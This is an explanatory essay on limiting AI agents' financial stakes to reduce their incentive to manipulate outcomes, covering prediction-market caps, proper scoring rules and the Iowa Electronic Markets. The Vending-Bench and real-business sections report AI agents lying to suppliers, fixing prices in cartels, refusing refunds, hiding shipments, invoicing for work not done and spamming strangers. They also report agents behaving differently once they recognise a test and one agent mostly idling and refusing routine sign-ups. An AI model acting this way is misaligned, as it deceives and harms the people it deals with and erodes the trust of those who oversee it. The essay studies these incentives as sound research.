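# Limiting an AI agent's stakes to reduce its incentive to manipulate outcomes

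## How a limit on stakes is meant to weaken the incentive to manipulate

An agent's stake in an event is what it gains or loses depending on the outcome. People who can influence an event and also profit from it have a reason to interfere, and one remedy is to keep the profit small by capping their stake. A cap is any upper limit on the stake, whether it limits the number of contracts, money spent, possible losses or possible winnings. Keeping the profit small has a long history as a remedy in insurance and commodity trading. It is now also relevant to AI agents, which are programs that use software tools to pursue a goal over many steps, sometimes with money to spend.

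Suppose a company uses an AI agent to schedule tests of a new software product. The company also runs an internal market on whether the project will miss its deadline, and the agent trades there. It holds 1,000 contracts, each of which pays $1 if the project finishes late. The agent may know more about the schedule than anyone else, which is a good reason to let it trade. But it can also reorder the tests to make the project finish late and collect $1,000.

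### Contracts and kinds of manipulation

The agent's holdings are event contracts. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, has no statutory definition of the term, but its *Prediction Markets* (2026), a request for public comment, applies it to contracts whose payoff depends on some occurrence and is typically all or nothing. A prediction market is a venue for trading them. People usually read a contract's price as a probability. In an example from the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets*, a $1 contract trading at $0.60 suggests a 60% chance that the event will happen. Trading on CFTC-registered prediction markets exceeded $25 billion in 2025, according to the CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026).

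Outcome manipulation means acting on the world, or on the body that declares the result, so that one's stake pays off. Examples include delaying the software tests and bribing the official who records the completion date. *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities*, by the law professors Macey and Enriques (2026), uses "corruption-prone event contracts" for contracts that invite such conduct because a participant can materially influence the event. A single trader can corrupt a contract on a referee's next call far more easily than one on a national unemployment rate.

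Price manipulation is trading to move a market price away from what the available information supports. A trader might do this to draw in followers and sell to them at the inflated price, or to influence someone who uses the market price to make decisions. Macey and Enriques regard simple price manipulation as usually self-defeating in event contracts, because the manipulator buys at a price she believes is wrong and the contract still settles at zero or one. That argument relies on other traders being able to trade against the manipulator. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026), a simulation study, examines a rich and biased trader among others who partly follow the market price. It starts from the premise that well-funded traders may hold a price away from the evidence for meaningful periods. A cap on stakes restricts the manipulator's money, but it also restricts the money of anyone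 who would trade against the distortion.

A trader corners a market by controlling so much of a good, and of the contracts to receive it, that those who have promised to deliver the good cannot find it elsewhere and must pay the trader's price. The large position provides both the means of manipulation and the reward, so a cap on positions limits both. With the late software project, a cap limits only the reward, because the agent can delay the tests however many contracts it owns.

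Many contracts avoid delivery through cash settlement, a closing payment based on a published price. Traders then don't have to compete for physical goods, but they have a reason to distort the published price. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, studied five-minute contracts on the prediction market Polymarket that paid $1 if Bitcoin ended the interval no lower than it began, so manipulating Bitcoin's price could also manipulate the contracts' outcome. After the contracts launched, net order flow on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, rose by about 50% in the final ten seconds before settlement, and part of the resulting price movement reversed within another ten seconds.

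### The basic condition

Dai and colleagues take from earlier work on cash settlement a simple rule: manipulation pays when the gain on the position exceeds the cost of the push. For event contracts the rule fits on one line. Let *N* be the number of $1 contracts the agent holds, *d* the amount by which manipulation raises the probability of a payout, and *C* the cost of manipulating. Manipulation pays only if

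*N* × *d* > *C*.

Suppose that delaying the project costs the agent $200 and raises the chance of a late finish by 30 percentage points, so *d* is 0.30. The expected value of each contract then rises by 30 cents, and the agent needs more than 200 / 0.30 contracts, or at least 667, to come out ahead. With the 1,000 contracts in the example, the delay adds $300 to the agent's expected winnings, which is $100 more than it costs. With 600 contracts, it adds only $180, so the agent does better not to delay the project.

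The condition is the same whether the agent already owns the contracts or buys them planning to cause a delay, provided the price it pays equals the probability of a late finish without interference. Without interference, the purchase would break even on average, so all the profit comes from *d*. If the agent's own buying drives the price up, or if other traders suspect a delay and charge more, the profit shrinks and the threshold rises. The condition also assumes that the agent weighs expected gains against costs in money, which would have to be tested for any given AI system.

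*C* covers everything the manipulator gives up: labor, bribes, computing time, and any penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. It excludes the damage to everyone else. In a chapter of Hahn and Tetlock's *Information Markets* (2006), the economist Robin Hanson describes how Roger Duronio, an employee of the brokerage PaineWebber, put $20,000 in 2002 into options that would pay off if the company's share price fell. Duronio then set off a destructive program in a thousand of its computers, causing $3 million in damage. The share price did not fall, and investigators soon caught him. Because a modest stake was enough to motivate harm 150 times its size, a regulator judging whether a cap is low enough has to compare it with *C* rather than with the harm at risk.

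### A cap on spending does not cap the payout

A position limit is a cap on the number of contracts one trader may hold. US law directs exchanges to adopt such limits, or a looser form of oversight, where necessary to reduce the threat of manipulation. A budget limit caps the money an agent can spend or lose, and a payout cap limits what it can collect. For contracts that pay exactly $1, a position limit and a payout cap are equivalent. A budget limit differs from both because the number of contracts a given sum buys depends on the price.

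With a budget limit of $250 and the same $200 delay, the results are as follows.

| Price of a "late" contract | Contracts that $250 buys | Expected gain from the delay | Does the delay pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 500 | $150.00 | No |
| $0.40 | 625 | $187.50 | No |
| $0.20 | 1,250 | $375.00 | Yes |
| $0.05 | 5,000 | $1,500.00 | Yes |

The $250 limit removes the incentive at a price of $0.40, but at $0.05 it permits a position more than seven times the threshold. It works only at prices above $0.375, where $250 buys just under 667 contracts. To rule out the delay at $0.05, the company would have to lower the budget to about $33, which would let an honest trader buy few contracts when the price is $0.50.

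The weakness of a budget limit is that it gives the most leverage to a trader who bets on an unlikely event, which may be unlikely precisely because it will not happen unless somebody intervenes. A trader on the opposite side has almost no leverage, because contracts that pay if the project finishes on time would cost about $0.95 each, and $250 buys only 263 of them.

Macey and Enriques cite trades on Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela that show how large a payout a small outlay can bring. The trader risked $38,533 at an average price of $0.074 and made about $485,346. The trader is suspected of using inside information, and nobody suggests that the trader caused the event. But $38,533 buys roughly 520,000 contracts at that price, and an action that raised the event's probability by one percentage point would be worth about $5,200 to someone holding that many.

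Insurance law limits the payout. Macey and Enriques explain that the law does not allow a fire policy to pay 200% of the insured house's value, because the owner would then profit from a fire. Limiting the premium would not remove this incentive, because premiums for unlikely losses are already low. In 1774, British law applied the same reasoning to life insurance by limiting recovery to the value of the policyholder's interest in the life insured.

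Limiting how much a trader can lose usually has the same effect as limiting how much the trader can spend. The CFTC noted in March 2026 that event contracts were fully collateralized, meaning that traders put up in advance the most they could lose. If exchanges allowed trading on margin, traders would put up only part of that amount, and a limit on cash paid in would permit larger positions than an equal limit on possible losses.

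### Fixed costs and gradual costs

So far the agent has had one choice, to delay the project for $200 or to leave it alone. Often there is a range of choices, and the agent can delay the project slightly at very little cost. Suppose that effort *m* raises the probability by *a* × *m* and costs ½*km*², so that each further unit of effort costs more than the one before. The agent's expected profit from manipulating is

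*Nam* − ½*km*².

At effort *m*, another unit of effort is worth *Na* to the agent and costs *km*. The agent adds effort until the two are equal, at *m* = *Na*/*k*, so effort is proportional to the number of contracts, *N*. A cap that halves the position halves the effort and cuts the profit from manipulating to a quarter, but no cap above zero brings the effort to zero.

Suppose an hour of interference raises the chance of a late finish by one percentage point, and *k* is $1. An agent with 1,000 contracts interferes for ten hours, at a cost of $50, and gains $100. An agent with 100 contracts interferes for one hour, at a cost of 50 cents, and gains $1. The cap therefore reduces the distortion from ten percentage points to one. That is enough for many purposes, though the agent still has an incentive to make a late finish more likely.

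Suppose the agent must also spend a fixed $32 before it can interfere, perhaps to get around an access control. Its best achievable profit before that expense is *N*²*a*²/2*k*, which reaches $32 at 800 contracts. The agent does nothing if it holds fewer than 800, but just above 800 it interferes for a full eight hours, because the first small steps cost little once it has spent the $32. A cap just below 800 contracts therefore eliminates the manipulation, while a cap just above 800 achieves much less.

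The minimum effort and risk needed to manipulate an outcome, however small the stake, depend on the event. For attacks on large companies, the evidence suggests that this minimum is high. *Market Sabotage is Rare* reports few attempts to profit by betting against a company's shares and then damaging the company, and finds that only people who could trade with their own assets, do the damage in person and feel fairly safe from detection succeeded. One explanation, from Hanson's chapter in Hahn and Tetlock, is that a saboteur with the skill and a backer with the money must find each other in secret, and each approach risks exposure. Hanson considers project deadlines more vulnerable, because many employees could delay a project on their own. An AI agent that schedules tests is in a similar position to those employees. A slightly worse ordering of the tests looks like an ordinary mistake, so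 the minimum effort and risk may be close to zero. In that case, a cap on the agent's stakes should be expected to reduce interference without ending it.

In the extreme case, influence costs nothing. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014) models two traders who first trade on an outcome and then decide it by voting. The price starts at ½. If the first trader pushes it above ½, her best vote is for the event, regardless of her private information or what the other trader does. Voting is free in this model, so *C* is zero and the size of her position doesn't affect her vote. A cap would therefore reduce her winnings without changing how she votes.

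### Traders who choose both position and effort

The calculations above treat the number of contracts as given. In practice, an agent decides both how much to bet and how hard to interfere, and each choice affects the other. Other traders may also be interfering in the opposite direction. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2007) analyzed this situation in *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets*, which they believed to be the first formal treatment of outcome manipulation in prediction markets. Their main example is a corporate project with a deadline.

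In the model, traders start with different beliefs about the project, receive private information and learn from the market price. Each trader then chooses a position and how much to manipulate the outcome. Manipulation adds to or subtracts from the log odds of success. Its cost depends only on its size and rises at an increasing rate. Traders are risk-averse, and only this keeps their positions finite. As a simplification, they also take the price as given, so the model excludes price manipulation.

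The paper's first result is that a trader holds a net position in favor of success if and only if she manipulates upward. This holds because the cost curve is smooth and symmetric around zero, so a tiny effort costs almost nothing, while a trader with any position gains something from a tiny shift in probability. At her best level of effort, the cost of a further unit equals (π − *p*)/*A*, where π is her estimate of the chance of success, *p* is the market price, and *A* measures her aversion to risk. Her effort is zero only if she agrees with the price, in which case she holds no position.

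Ottaviani and Sørensen show that when an optimist and a pessimist are equally risk-averse, their efforts to influence the outcome generally cancel only in part. If the optimist ends up believing in a 50% chance of success and the pessimist in a 10% chance, the model gives a market price of 25% and positions of equal size on opposite sides. The optimist's belief is 25 points from the price and the pessimist's is 15. If the cost of effort is proportional to its square, the optimist exerts five-thirds as much effort as the pessimist, and two-fifths of the optimist's effort goes unopposed. The rest is wasted, as is all of the pessimist's, because they cancel out. The efforts are unequal because a given shift in the odds moves a probability of 50% much further than a probability of 10%, so the trader whose belief is nearer 50% gets more for the same effort. The efforts cancel exactly only when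 the price is 50%.

Ottaviani and Sørensen did not model a cap and left solutions to future work, so what follows is an inference from their results. A binding cap would reduce each trader's effort to manipulate the outcome, but traders would still take the easy first step, as in the simpler calculation above. Equal caps would not make opposing efforts equal, since the trader whose belief is nearer 50% would still get more from each unit of effort. If one large trader faced many small ones, a cap might bind only on the large trader. That would help if the large trader were the main source of manipulation, but net manipulation could increase if the large trader had mostly been offsetting the small traders' efforts.

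### What a cap leaves unchanged

A cap limits *N* but does not change the cost of manipulating. If a better tool lets the agent cause the same delay for $20, the threshold drops from 667 contracts to 67, and a cap of 600 is no longer safe. Setting a cap therefore requires estimates of *C* and *d*, which are hard to obtain. Zhang (2019) observes that regulators could use position limits to control the incentive to manipulate but lack measures of how manipulable a contract market is. Dutt and Harris (2005), in *Position limits for cash‐settled derivative contracts*, developed a model for limiting the positions that traders carry into final settlement, for use where surveillance is insufficient.

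Raising the cost of manipulation is sometimes easier than limiting stakes. In August 2026 Polymarket began settling its five-minute Bitcoin contracts on an average price, soon taken over the last 60 seconds, instead of the price at a single instant. A price push in the final ten seconds then moved the settlement price only a sixth as far. Dai and colleagues had identified 921 accounts as likely manipulators, which together made $7.4 million on manipulated contracts in the 79 days before the change. Over an equally long period afterward, the same accounts made $8,000, even though Polymarket had not capped anyone's position.

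The cap also does not cover outside stakes, which are interests in the outcome held elsewhere, such as a bonus, a reputation or a contract on another exchange. If a late finish would bring the agent another $500 from elsewhere, it needs only 167 contracts to make the $200 delay worthwhile. If the outside stake exceeds $667, it needs none. An outside stake can also work in the company's favor, and Hanson's proposal in Hahn and Tetlock relies on this. If an employee's reputation gains at least $200 when the project finishes on time, and the company thinks a $100 stake is enough to keep the employee honest, it can safely let the employee pay $50 for a contract that returns $100 if the project is late. An employee with no reputation at stake would first receive a bonus for on-time completion and could then trade that stake down to zero, but no further.

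A trader with an outside stake may not care about winning in the market. In *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*, Chen, Gao and colleagues consider a participant who distorts a market's prediction to influence a decision that depends on it. A payout cap does little to deter a trader who is willing to lose the bet. A budget limit does more, because it restricts how far the trader can push the price. However, a payout cap works better than a budget limit against an agent that delays a project to collect on cheap contracts.

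Finally, a cap on each account does not limit the number of accounts. Under a cap of 500 contracts, the software agent could gain at most $150 from a delay that costs it $200. With two accounts at the cap, it could gain $300 from the same delay. The second account might belong to a proxy, meaning a person, firm or agent that holds a position in its own name for someone else. The two might also be coordinated accounts, which act together whether or not they have the same owner. The standard response is aggregation, which applies the cap to the combined positions of accounts under common ownership, control or agreement. Its effectiveness depends on whether the exchange can discover the connection and on what an extra account costs to create. A similar problem arises when one delay pays off in several related contracts, and in 2026 the CFTC was still asking the public how exchanges should add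 up positions across similar events.

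## AI agents with a fixed budget: Vending-Bench and forecasting agents

A company that gives an AI agent $500 and no way to borrow knows the most the agent can lose, but not the most it can gain. Simulated businesses provide some of the best evidence on how much these two amounts can differ. The agents' stake in these simulations is their final bank balance rather than a bet on events. They can raise the balance through honest trade or by deceiving suppliers, refusing refunds and fixing prices.

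### A vending machine and $500

*Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) is a simulation in which an AI agent runs a vending machine. It mainly tests whether language models stay coherent over a long task, but it also tests their ability to acquire capital, which Petersson notes is necessary in many hypothetical scenarios of dangerous AI. Among the models of early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that failed, for example after the agent forgot an order.

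*Vending-Bench 2*, by the testing company Andon Labs, describes the current version, which gives the agent $500 and one simulated year. The agent searches the internet for suppliers, negotiates with them by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Some suppliers try to cheat it, others go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The machine costs $2 a day, and a run ends early if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The agent's instructions are to maximize its profits and its bank balance, and they state that it will be "judged solely" on that balance at the end of the year. In another version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. They can email and trade with one another, but each gets its own score.

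In mid-November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the single-agent standings with $16,484, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with $15,515, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Gemini 4 Carbon ended the year with 33 times its starting balance.

### Deception and price-fixing

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7 all lied to suppliers when Andon Labs tested them in September 2026. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, a price it had asked its own supplier for and failed to get. The new supplier matched the invented price, so a single email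 saved 35 cents a can.

GPT-6 Sol kept goods that nobody had charged it for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most customers' refund requests, and recorded in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

None of the three fixed prices, though an earlier model from Anthropic, Claude Opus 5, had proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its Arena games. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes a game between Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3. All three agents bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its price to $2.14, and Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. The agents could write to a "management" address for help, but management replied each time that it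 might or might not act, and it never did.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for the company's Opus 4.8. In one Arena run, Fable 5 ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" but later considered proposing it under the name of market stabilization.

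All of these agents started with little money, yet their conduct varied widely. Opus 5 colluded in every Arena game, while Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time. The two models faced different rivals, so the comparison is imperfect, but the size of the budget cannot explain the change. It is also unclear how much money the agents made through misconduct. Andon Labs found that GPT-6 Astra never lied, and the model outscored all three September models. But Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 deceived less than its predecessors and also made less money.

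Some agents recognized that they were in a simulation, which makes their behavior harder to interpret. A model may behave worse in a simulation because nobody gets hurt, or better because it expects an examiner to read its emails. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment to customers because they were "part of the simulation anyway". 新智元 reports that its successor, Fable 5.2, recalled details from the benchmark's paper and treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap. Fable 5.2 placed small, cautious orders and came twelfth, with $9,628.

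### Why a small starting balance does not limit the gain

The $500 in Vending-Bench limits only what the agent can spend before it earns anything. The agent spends its sales revenue on stock, so the limit rises with every profitable week. Growth from $500 to $16,484 in a year is about a third every month, if the pace is steady. An agent that bought event contracts with its earnings would outgrow its limit in the same way. In the software-testing example, a budget of about $33 was too small to make a delay profitable when contracts cost $0.05. At the same rate of growth, the agent would have $44 after one month, enough for 880 contracts, which is more than the 667 needed to make the delay profitable.

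A budget limit therefore keeps the stake small only if it applies to the agent's current balance. The company could withdraw profits at the end of each day, or cap the total the agent may have at risk at any one time. Both measures would also keep the agent from expanding an honest business, because it could not reinvest its profits.

Even a limit on the current balance would still allow much of the misconduct. The email with the invented soda price cost nothing to send. An agent that refuses a $3 refund is $3 richer whether it has $50 or $15,000, and under the instructions that $3 counts as much as $3 from honest sales. Under those instructions, misconduct counts against the agent only if it loses future business or brings a penalty that lowers the balance, and management imposed no penalties in the Arena game between Opus 5, Sol and Kimi K3.

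### Resources that a money limit does not count

An agent with an email account can ask other people for money. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents each received $300, an unlocked computer and the instruction to make as much money as possible. Within 72 hours, they had sent strangers invoices for $12,431, nearly six times their combined budgets. One agent, running on Qwen 3.8, accounted for almost all of this. After email providers blocked its messages, it began sending invoices for work it had not done. Another agent, running on Grok 4.5, collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from an online forum and sent them spam. The agents had no revenue, and Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices at once. The budgets played no part in stopping the agents, which spent only about $360 of the $2,100 available.

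The same agents used about $2,800 worth of computing to run the models, more than all their budgets combined. Vending-Bench also leaves computing out of the score. Andon Labs reports that a simulated year costs $810 in fees with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol, and neither sum is deducted from the agent's balance. If an operator pays for computing separately, an agent can use it freely to persuade people, find weaknesses in a contract's rules or do anything else that moves an outcome, and a cap on its cash will not limit that use.

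Rules about conduct can restrict some behavior that budgets don't. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a test with real money that ended in December 2026, three models each ran five businesses. Each business had $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, email and the ability to start further agents (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). The rules banned unsolicited messages and required easy refunds. All 15 businesses lost money, $2,742 in total, so the growth in the vending simulation has not yet carried over to the real economy. GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least, $89 on average, by doing almost nothing, and it made no sales. It also refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf. Gemini 4 Neon twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms.

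Accepting terms of service is an example of delegated authority, the power to make commitments on someone else's behalf. An agent that can sign a contract, approve a colleague's work or schedule a test can affect an outcome without spending anything.

Payment systems for AI agents limit spending to protect the payer from losses through error, theft or an overeager agent. Under the Agent Payments Protocol, which Google announced in September 2025, a user can sign a mandate in advance specifying what the agent should buy and conditions such as a maximum price. Stripe's Shared Payment Tokens, from the same month, let an agent pay a particular seller up to a set amount within a set time. These spending limits do not measure what the agent or its owner gains from an event. A $50 authorization is a modest risk for the cardholder, but it buys 1,000 contracts at $0.05 each, more than enough to make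 the delay worthwhile. Restricting the seller and the product does more, because it can keep the agent out of betting markets altogether.

### Making every reward smaller

Developers often train or instruct agents with a numerical reward instead of money. Making all the rewards smaller doesn't change which actions an agent that maximizes expected reward will prefer, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number keeps the actions in the same order. Suppose the delay raises the agent's expected reward by 300 points without sacrificing anything else it values. Dividing all rewards by 100 reduces the gain to 3 points, but the agent is still better off with the delay. Some training methods also divide rewards by their spread before using them, which cancels any such rescaling.

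Reducing the reward for manipulating an outcome helps only if the agent would also lose something by manipulating it. Suppose the agent can gain 300 points from the contracts by delaying the project, but would lose a separate 200-point reward for finishing on time. It gains more than it loses, so it delays. If the developer halves only the reward from the contracts, the agent would gain 150 points and lose 200, so it does not delay. But if the developer halves both rewards, the agent would gain 150 points and lose only 100, so it still delays. A penalty for delay works like the separate reward, provided that the developer does not reduce it along with the reward from the contracts.

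Much of what deters current AI models from manipulating outcomes seems to come from training. Fable 5 lied and colluded but would not commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it do so. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids what is easy to detect rather than what does the most harm. If that is right, training would deter such an agent less wherever detection is unlikely, such as when it puts software tests in a slightly worse order.

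Unlike rescaling, a ceiling removes the reward for earning more than a set amount. If Vending-Bench counted only the first $5,000 of the final balance, an agent sure of earning $8,000 honestly would have no reason to fix prices. An agent on course for $4,000 would have as much reason as before. The same is true of an agent that expected $5,000 but was unsure of it, because a cartel could raise its chance of reaching the ceiling from, say, 90% to 99%. A ceiling therefore works best when it is low enough for an agent to reach easily and honestly, but a ceiling that low doesn't reward exceptional work.

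Risk aversion differs too, and it can make smaller stakes more dangerous. Suppose an agent has $1,000 and judges outcomes by the square root of its wealth, a common way to model risk aversion. It can try a manipulation with a 55% chance of winning $900 and a 45% chance of being caught and fined $900. The agent declines because the average square root of its wealth would fall from 31.6 to 28.5. If the company divides both the prize and the fine by ten, the average rises to 31.7 and the agent accepts. A risk-averse agent treats small gambles almost as a risk-neutral one does, and this gamble makes money on average. To deter the agent, the company should shrink the prize but keep the fine at $900.

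### Forecasts that change what they predict

An agent with no money still has a stake if its reward depends on the accuracy of its forecasts. Such agents are now good enough to be worth consulting. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, in a comparison by the forecasting platform Metaculus on questions from May to August 2026. The gap had been 20 points a year earlier. As more people act on such forecasts, the forecasts have more influence on events.

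The usual way to reward a forecaster is a proper scoring rule, which gives the highest expected score for reporting honestly. One example pays $100 × (1 − *e*²), where *e* is the difference between the forecast and the result, and the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Nearly all such rules depend on the assumption that neither the forecaster nor the person asking can influence the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces this assumption to a 1956 paper by McCarthy.

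Suppose instead that managers read an agent's forecast of the chance that a project will finish late, and move staff away from projects that look likely to finish late. If the actual chance is then 30% plus half the forecast, the only accurate forecast is 60%, because 30% plus half of 60% is 60%.

| Forecast of a late finish | Actual chance it produces | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | $70 |
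| 60% | 60% | $76 |
| 100% | 80% | $80 |

The agent earns the most by announcing that the project is certain to be late. This forecast is off by 20 points, but announcing it makes the outcome more predictable, and under this rule the agent gains more from the predictability than it loses from the error. Paying the agent $1 instead of $100 would not change which forecast earns the most.

In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) analyze this problem in general. They call a forecast a fixed point if it matches the forecaster's beliefs after publication, as 60% does here. They show that forecasts that maximize the expected score are generally not fixed points, and give bounds on how inaccurate they can be. For questions with two outcomes, if the forecast's influence is bounded, some scoring rules bring the score-maximizing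 forecast arbitrarily close to a fixed point, but no rule can do this for questions with more than two outcomes.

A rule simple enough to check by hand illustrates the remedy. Let *r* be the forecast, let *y* be 1 if the project is late and 0 if not, and pay in proportion to

*e*^(*Kr*) × (1 + *K*(*y* − *r*)),

where *e* is now the mathematical constant 2.718… and *K* is a number that the company chooses. The rule is proper, and raising *K* makes it punish inaccuracy more heavily relative to what the agent can gain by steering the outcome. In the staffing example, the best forecast is 0.6 + 1/*K*. With *K* at 10, the agent predicts 70% and the actual chance is 65%, so the error drops from 20 points to 5. With *K* at 50, the error is 1 point.

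The remedy needs payments of very different sizes. If the company sets *K* at 10 and scales the rule so that the agent can win at most $100, a forecast of 100% risks a loss of $900, while a forecast of 0% earns at most about 5 cents. The company can shrink all these payments in proportion without changing the best forecast, but it cannot cut off the largest ones, because the steepness of the payments keeps the agent accurate. Capping losses at $100 would therefore stop the rule from working, and the conflict between limiting losses and keeping the agent accurate grows quickly as *K* increases.

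The failure with three outcomes has a geometric cause. Forecasts of two outcomes lie on a line, so the rule only has to penalize errors along that line. With three outcomes, the possible forecasts fill a triangle, and those that earn the same expected reward when reported honestly form curves across it. Keeping errors small everywhere would require all these curves to bend tightly, but a tightly bent curve cannot stretch across the triangle. So no scoring rule can guarantee nearly honest answers for a company that wants to know whether a project will be early, on time or late.

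Oesterheld and colleagues also considered other definitions of the forecaster's best choice. Under one of these, performative stability, a forecast is best if it scores highest against the probabilities it has produced, with those probabilities held fixed. This standard favors fixed points, even when there are three or more outcomes. It does not have the forecaster compare the futures that different forecasts would bring about. An employer cannot stop a human expert from making that comparison, but a developer may be able to train an AI system without ever rewarding it for doing so.

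The 2025 paper studies another approach, conditional forecasts. The agent could state the chance of a late finish if managers move the staff and the chance if they do not. If the forecast affects the project only through that decision, it cannot change either probability. But managers can check only the forecast for the option they choose. Suppose the project has a 95% chance of being late if the staff leave and a 50% chance if they stay. An agent paid by the squared-error rule expects about $95 if the staff leave and $75 if they stay, so it gains by claiming a 99% chance of lateness if they stay. The managers then move the staff and never find out that the claim was false.

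### Rewarding the outcome as well as the forecast

The agent in the staffing example influences the project only through its forecast. An agent that schedules the tests can also act on the project directly and then forecast the result accurately. A scoring rule that guarantees perfectly honest forecasts does not prevent this. Under the squared-error rule, an honest agent that thinks the project has a 50% chance of finishing late expects $75. If it can make the project certain to be late, it can honestly forecast 100% and receive $100.

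In *Prediction Mechanisms That Do Not Incentivize Undesirable Actions*, Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) fully describe the proper scoring rules under which a forecaster never gains by making things worse for the person who pays. They call these rules principal-aligned. For a question with two outcomes, adding a large enough bonus for the good outcome makes the squared-error rule principal-aligned. If the company pays an extra $100 when the project is on time, the honest agent that sees a 50% chance of this expects $125, and making the project late for certain would reduce this to $100. A $50 bonus is too small, because an agent that already puts the chance of a late finish above 50% would still gain by making it certain.

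The bonus gives the agent a larger stake than before, but in the outcome the company wants. Hanson's proposal to give employees a bonus for on-time completion before they trade uses the same idea. These bonuses become expensive when many forecasters take part, because each could interfere and so each needs one. Shi, Conitzer and Guo prove that, in the worst case, the cost relative to an ordinary mechanism rises in proportion to the number of forecasters. The company also has to be careful about what it rewards, because an agent with a bonus for finishing on time has no reason to delay the tests but does have a reason to skip some of them.

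Audits are another addition to the scoring rule. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) included audits in a model of forecasts that influence a yes-or-no event. Strictly proper rules, under which only the honest forecast earns the highest expected score, failed to deter manipulation in this model, but a simple class of other rules removed the incentive. Like the remedy from Oesterheld and colleagues, this result covers questions with two outcomes.

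### What the agent's owner stands to gain

All these rules affect the agent's own reward, but an AI agent usually works for someone. If its owner holds shares that will rise in value when a forecast changes, the owner can tell the agent to move the forecast and accept the loss.

Chen, Gao and colleagues found that how well a market copes with such an outside stake depends heavily on what the other traders know. If everyone knows about the stake, the market price can in many cases still come to reflect all the private information. A trader with favorable information proves it by making a trade so costly that it would not be worthwhile for someone with unfavorable information, so the others can trust the new price. If the others are unsure whether an outside stake exists, and it would be large enough, they can no longer rely on the price in this way, and the market loses information.

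For AI agents, this suggests that an operator should disclose the owner's interests as well as cap the agent's budget. The two measures can conflict, because a trader with an interest in the outcome gains credibility by making a costly trade, and a tight budget may prevent that trade. Other traders would then learn nothing from an agent that has good information.

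## The Iowa Electronic Markets and the $500 account

A market can produce accurate forecasts even when each trader has a small budget. The University of Iowa runs the Iowa Electronic Markets, a real-money prediction market, for research, and traders may deposit no more than $500. Berg and Rietz, who both work at the university, report in *Market Design, Manipulation, and Accuracy in Political Prediction Markets* (2014) that in comparisons with 964 national polls, the market's prices were closer to the election result 74% of the time. Other economists have tried to manipulate the prices to see how much a small account can move them.

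### Contracts and regulatory letters

The market began in 1988 and offers two kinds of contract on presidential elections. A vote-share contract pays $1 times a candidate's share of the votes for the two major parties, so it pays 51 cents if the candidate gets 51%, and its price is a forecast of that share. A winner-takes-all contract pays $1 if the candidate gets the most votes nationwide, even if another candidate wins the Electoral College, so its price is a forecast of the candidate's chance of winning the popular vote.

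In December 1991 George Neumann, an economics professor at Iowa, wrote to the CFTC to ask whether a market on the 1992 election would fall under federal regulation. The CFTC's *No-Action Letters Concerning the University of Iowa's Iowa Electronic Markets* (2005) lists the correspondence. CFTC staff replied on February 5, 1992 that they would not recommend enforcement action if the market ran without registering. They relied on Neumann's account that four professors would run the market without pay or advertising, fewer than 1,000 people would trade, and nobody would invest more than $500. Participants typically invested $25 or less. The staff based their decision partly on the academic purpose and the unpaid operators, and they did not discuss manipulation.

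A second letter, of June 18, 1993, replaced the terms of the first and extended the permission to contracts on economic indicators and some exchange rates. The CFTC's *Concept Release on the Appropriate Regulatory Treatment of Event Contracts* (2008) summarizes the letter's conditions. Each submarket could admit between 1,000 and 2,000 traders, no trader could risk more than $500 in any one submarket, and the university could not make a profit. Traders could therefore have at most $1 million at risk in a submarket. PredictIt, a later research market, limits traders to $3,500 per contract under similar relief, according to its *Why is there a $3,500 limit to how much I can buy*.

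### What the $500 limit counts

The market applies its limit to deposits. A 2022 form from the Iowa Electronic Markets states that the investments traders send in cannot exceed $500, and the *IEM Prospectus* for the 2026 House elections permits investments of $5 to $500. Traders can move their cash freely between markets. Berg and Rietz explain that the limit renews with each election cycle.

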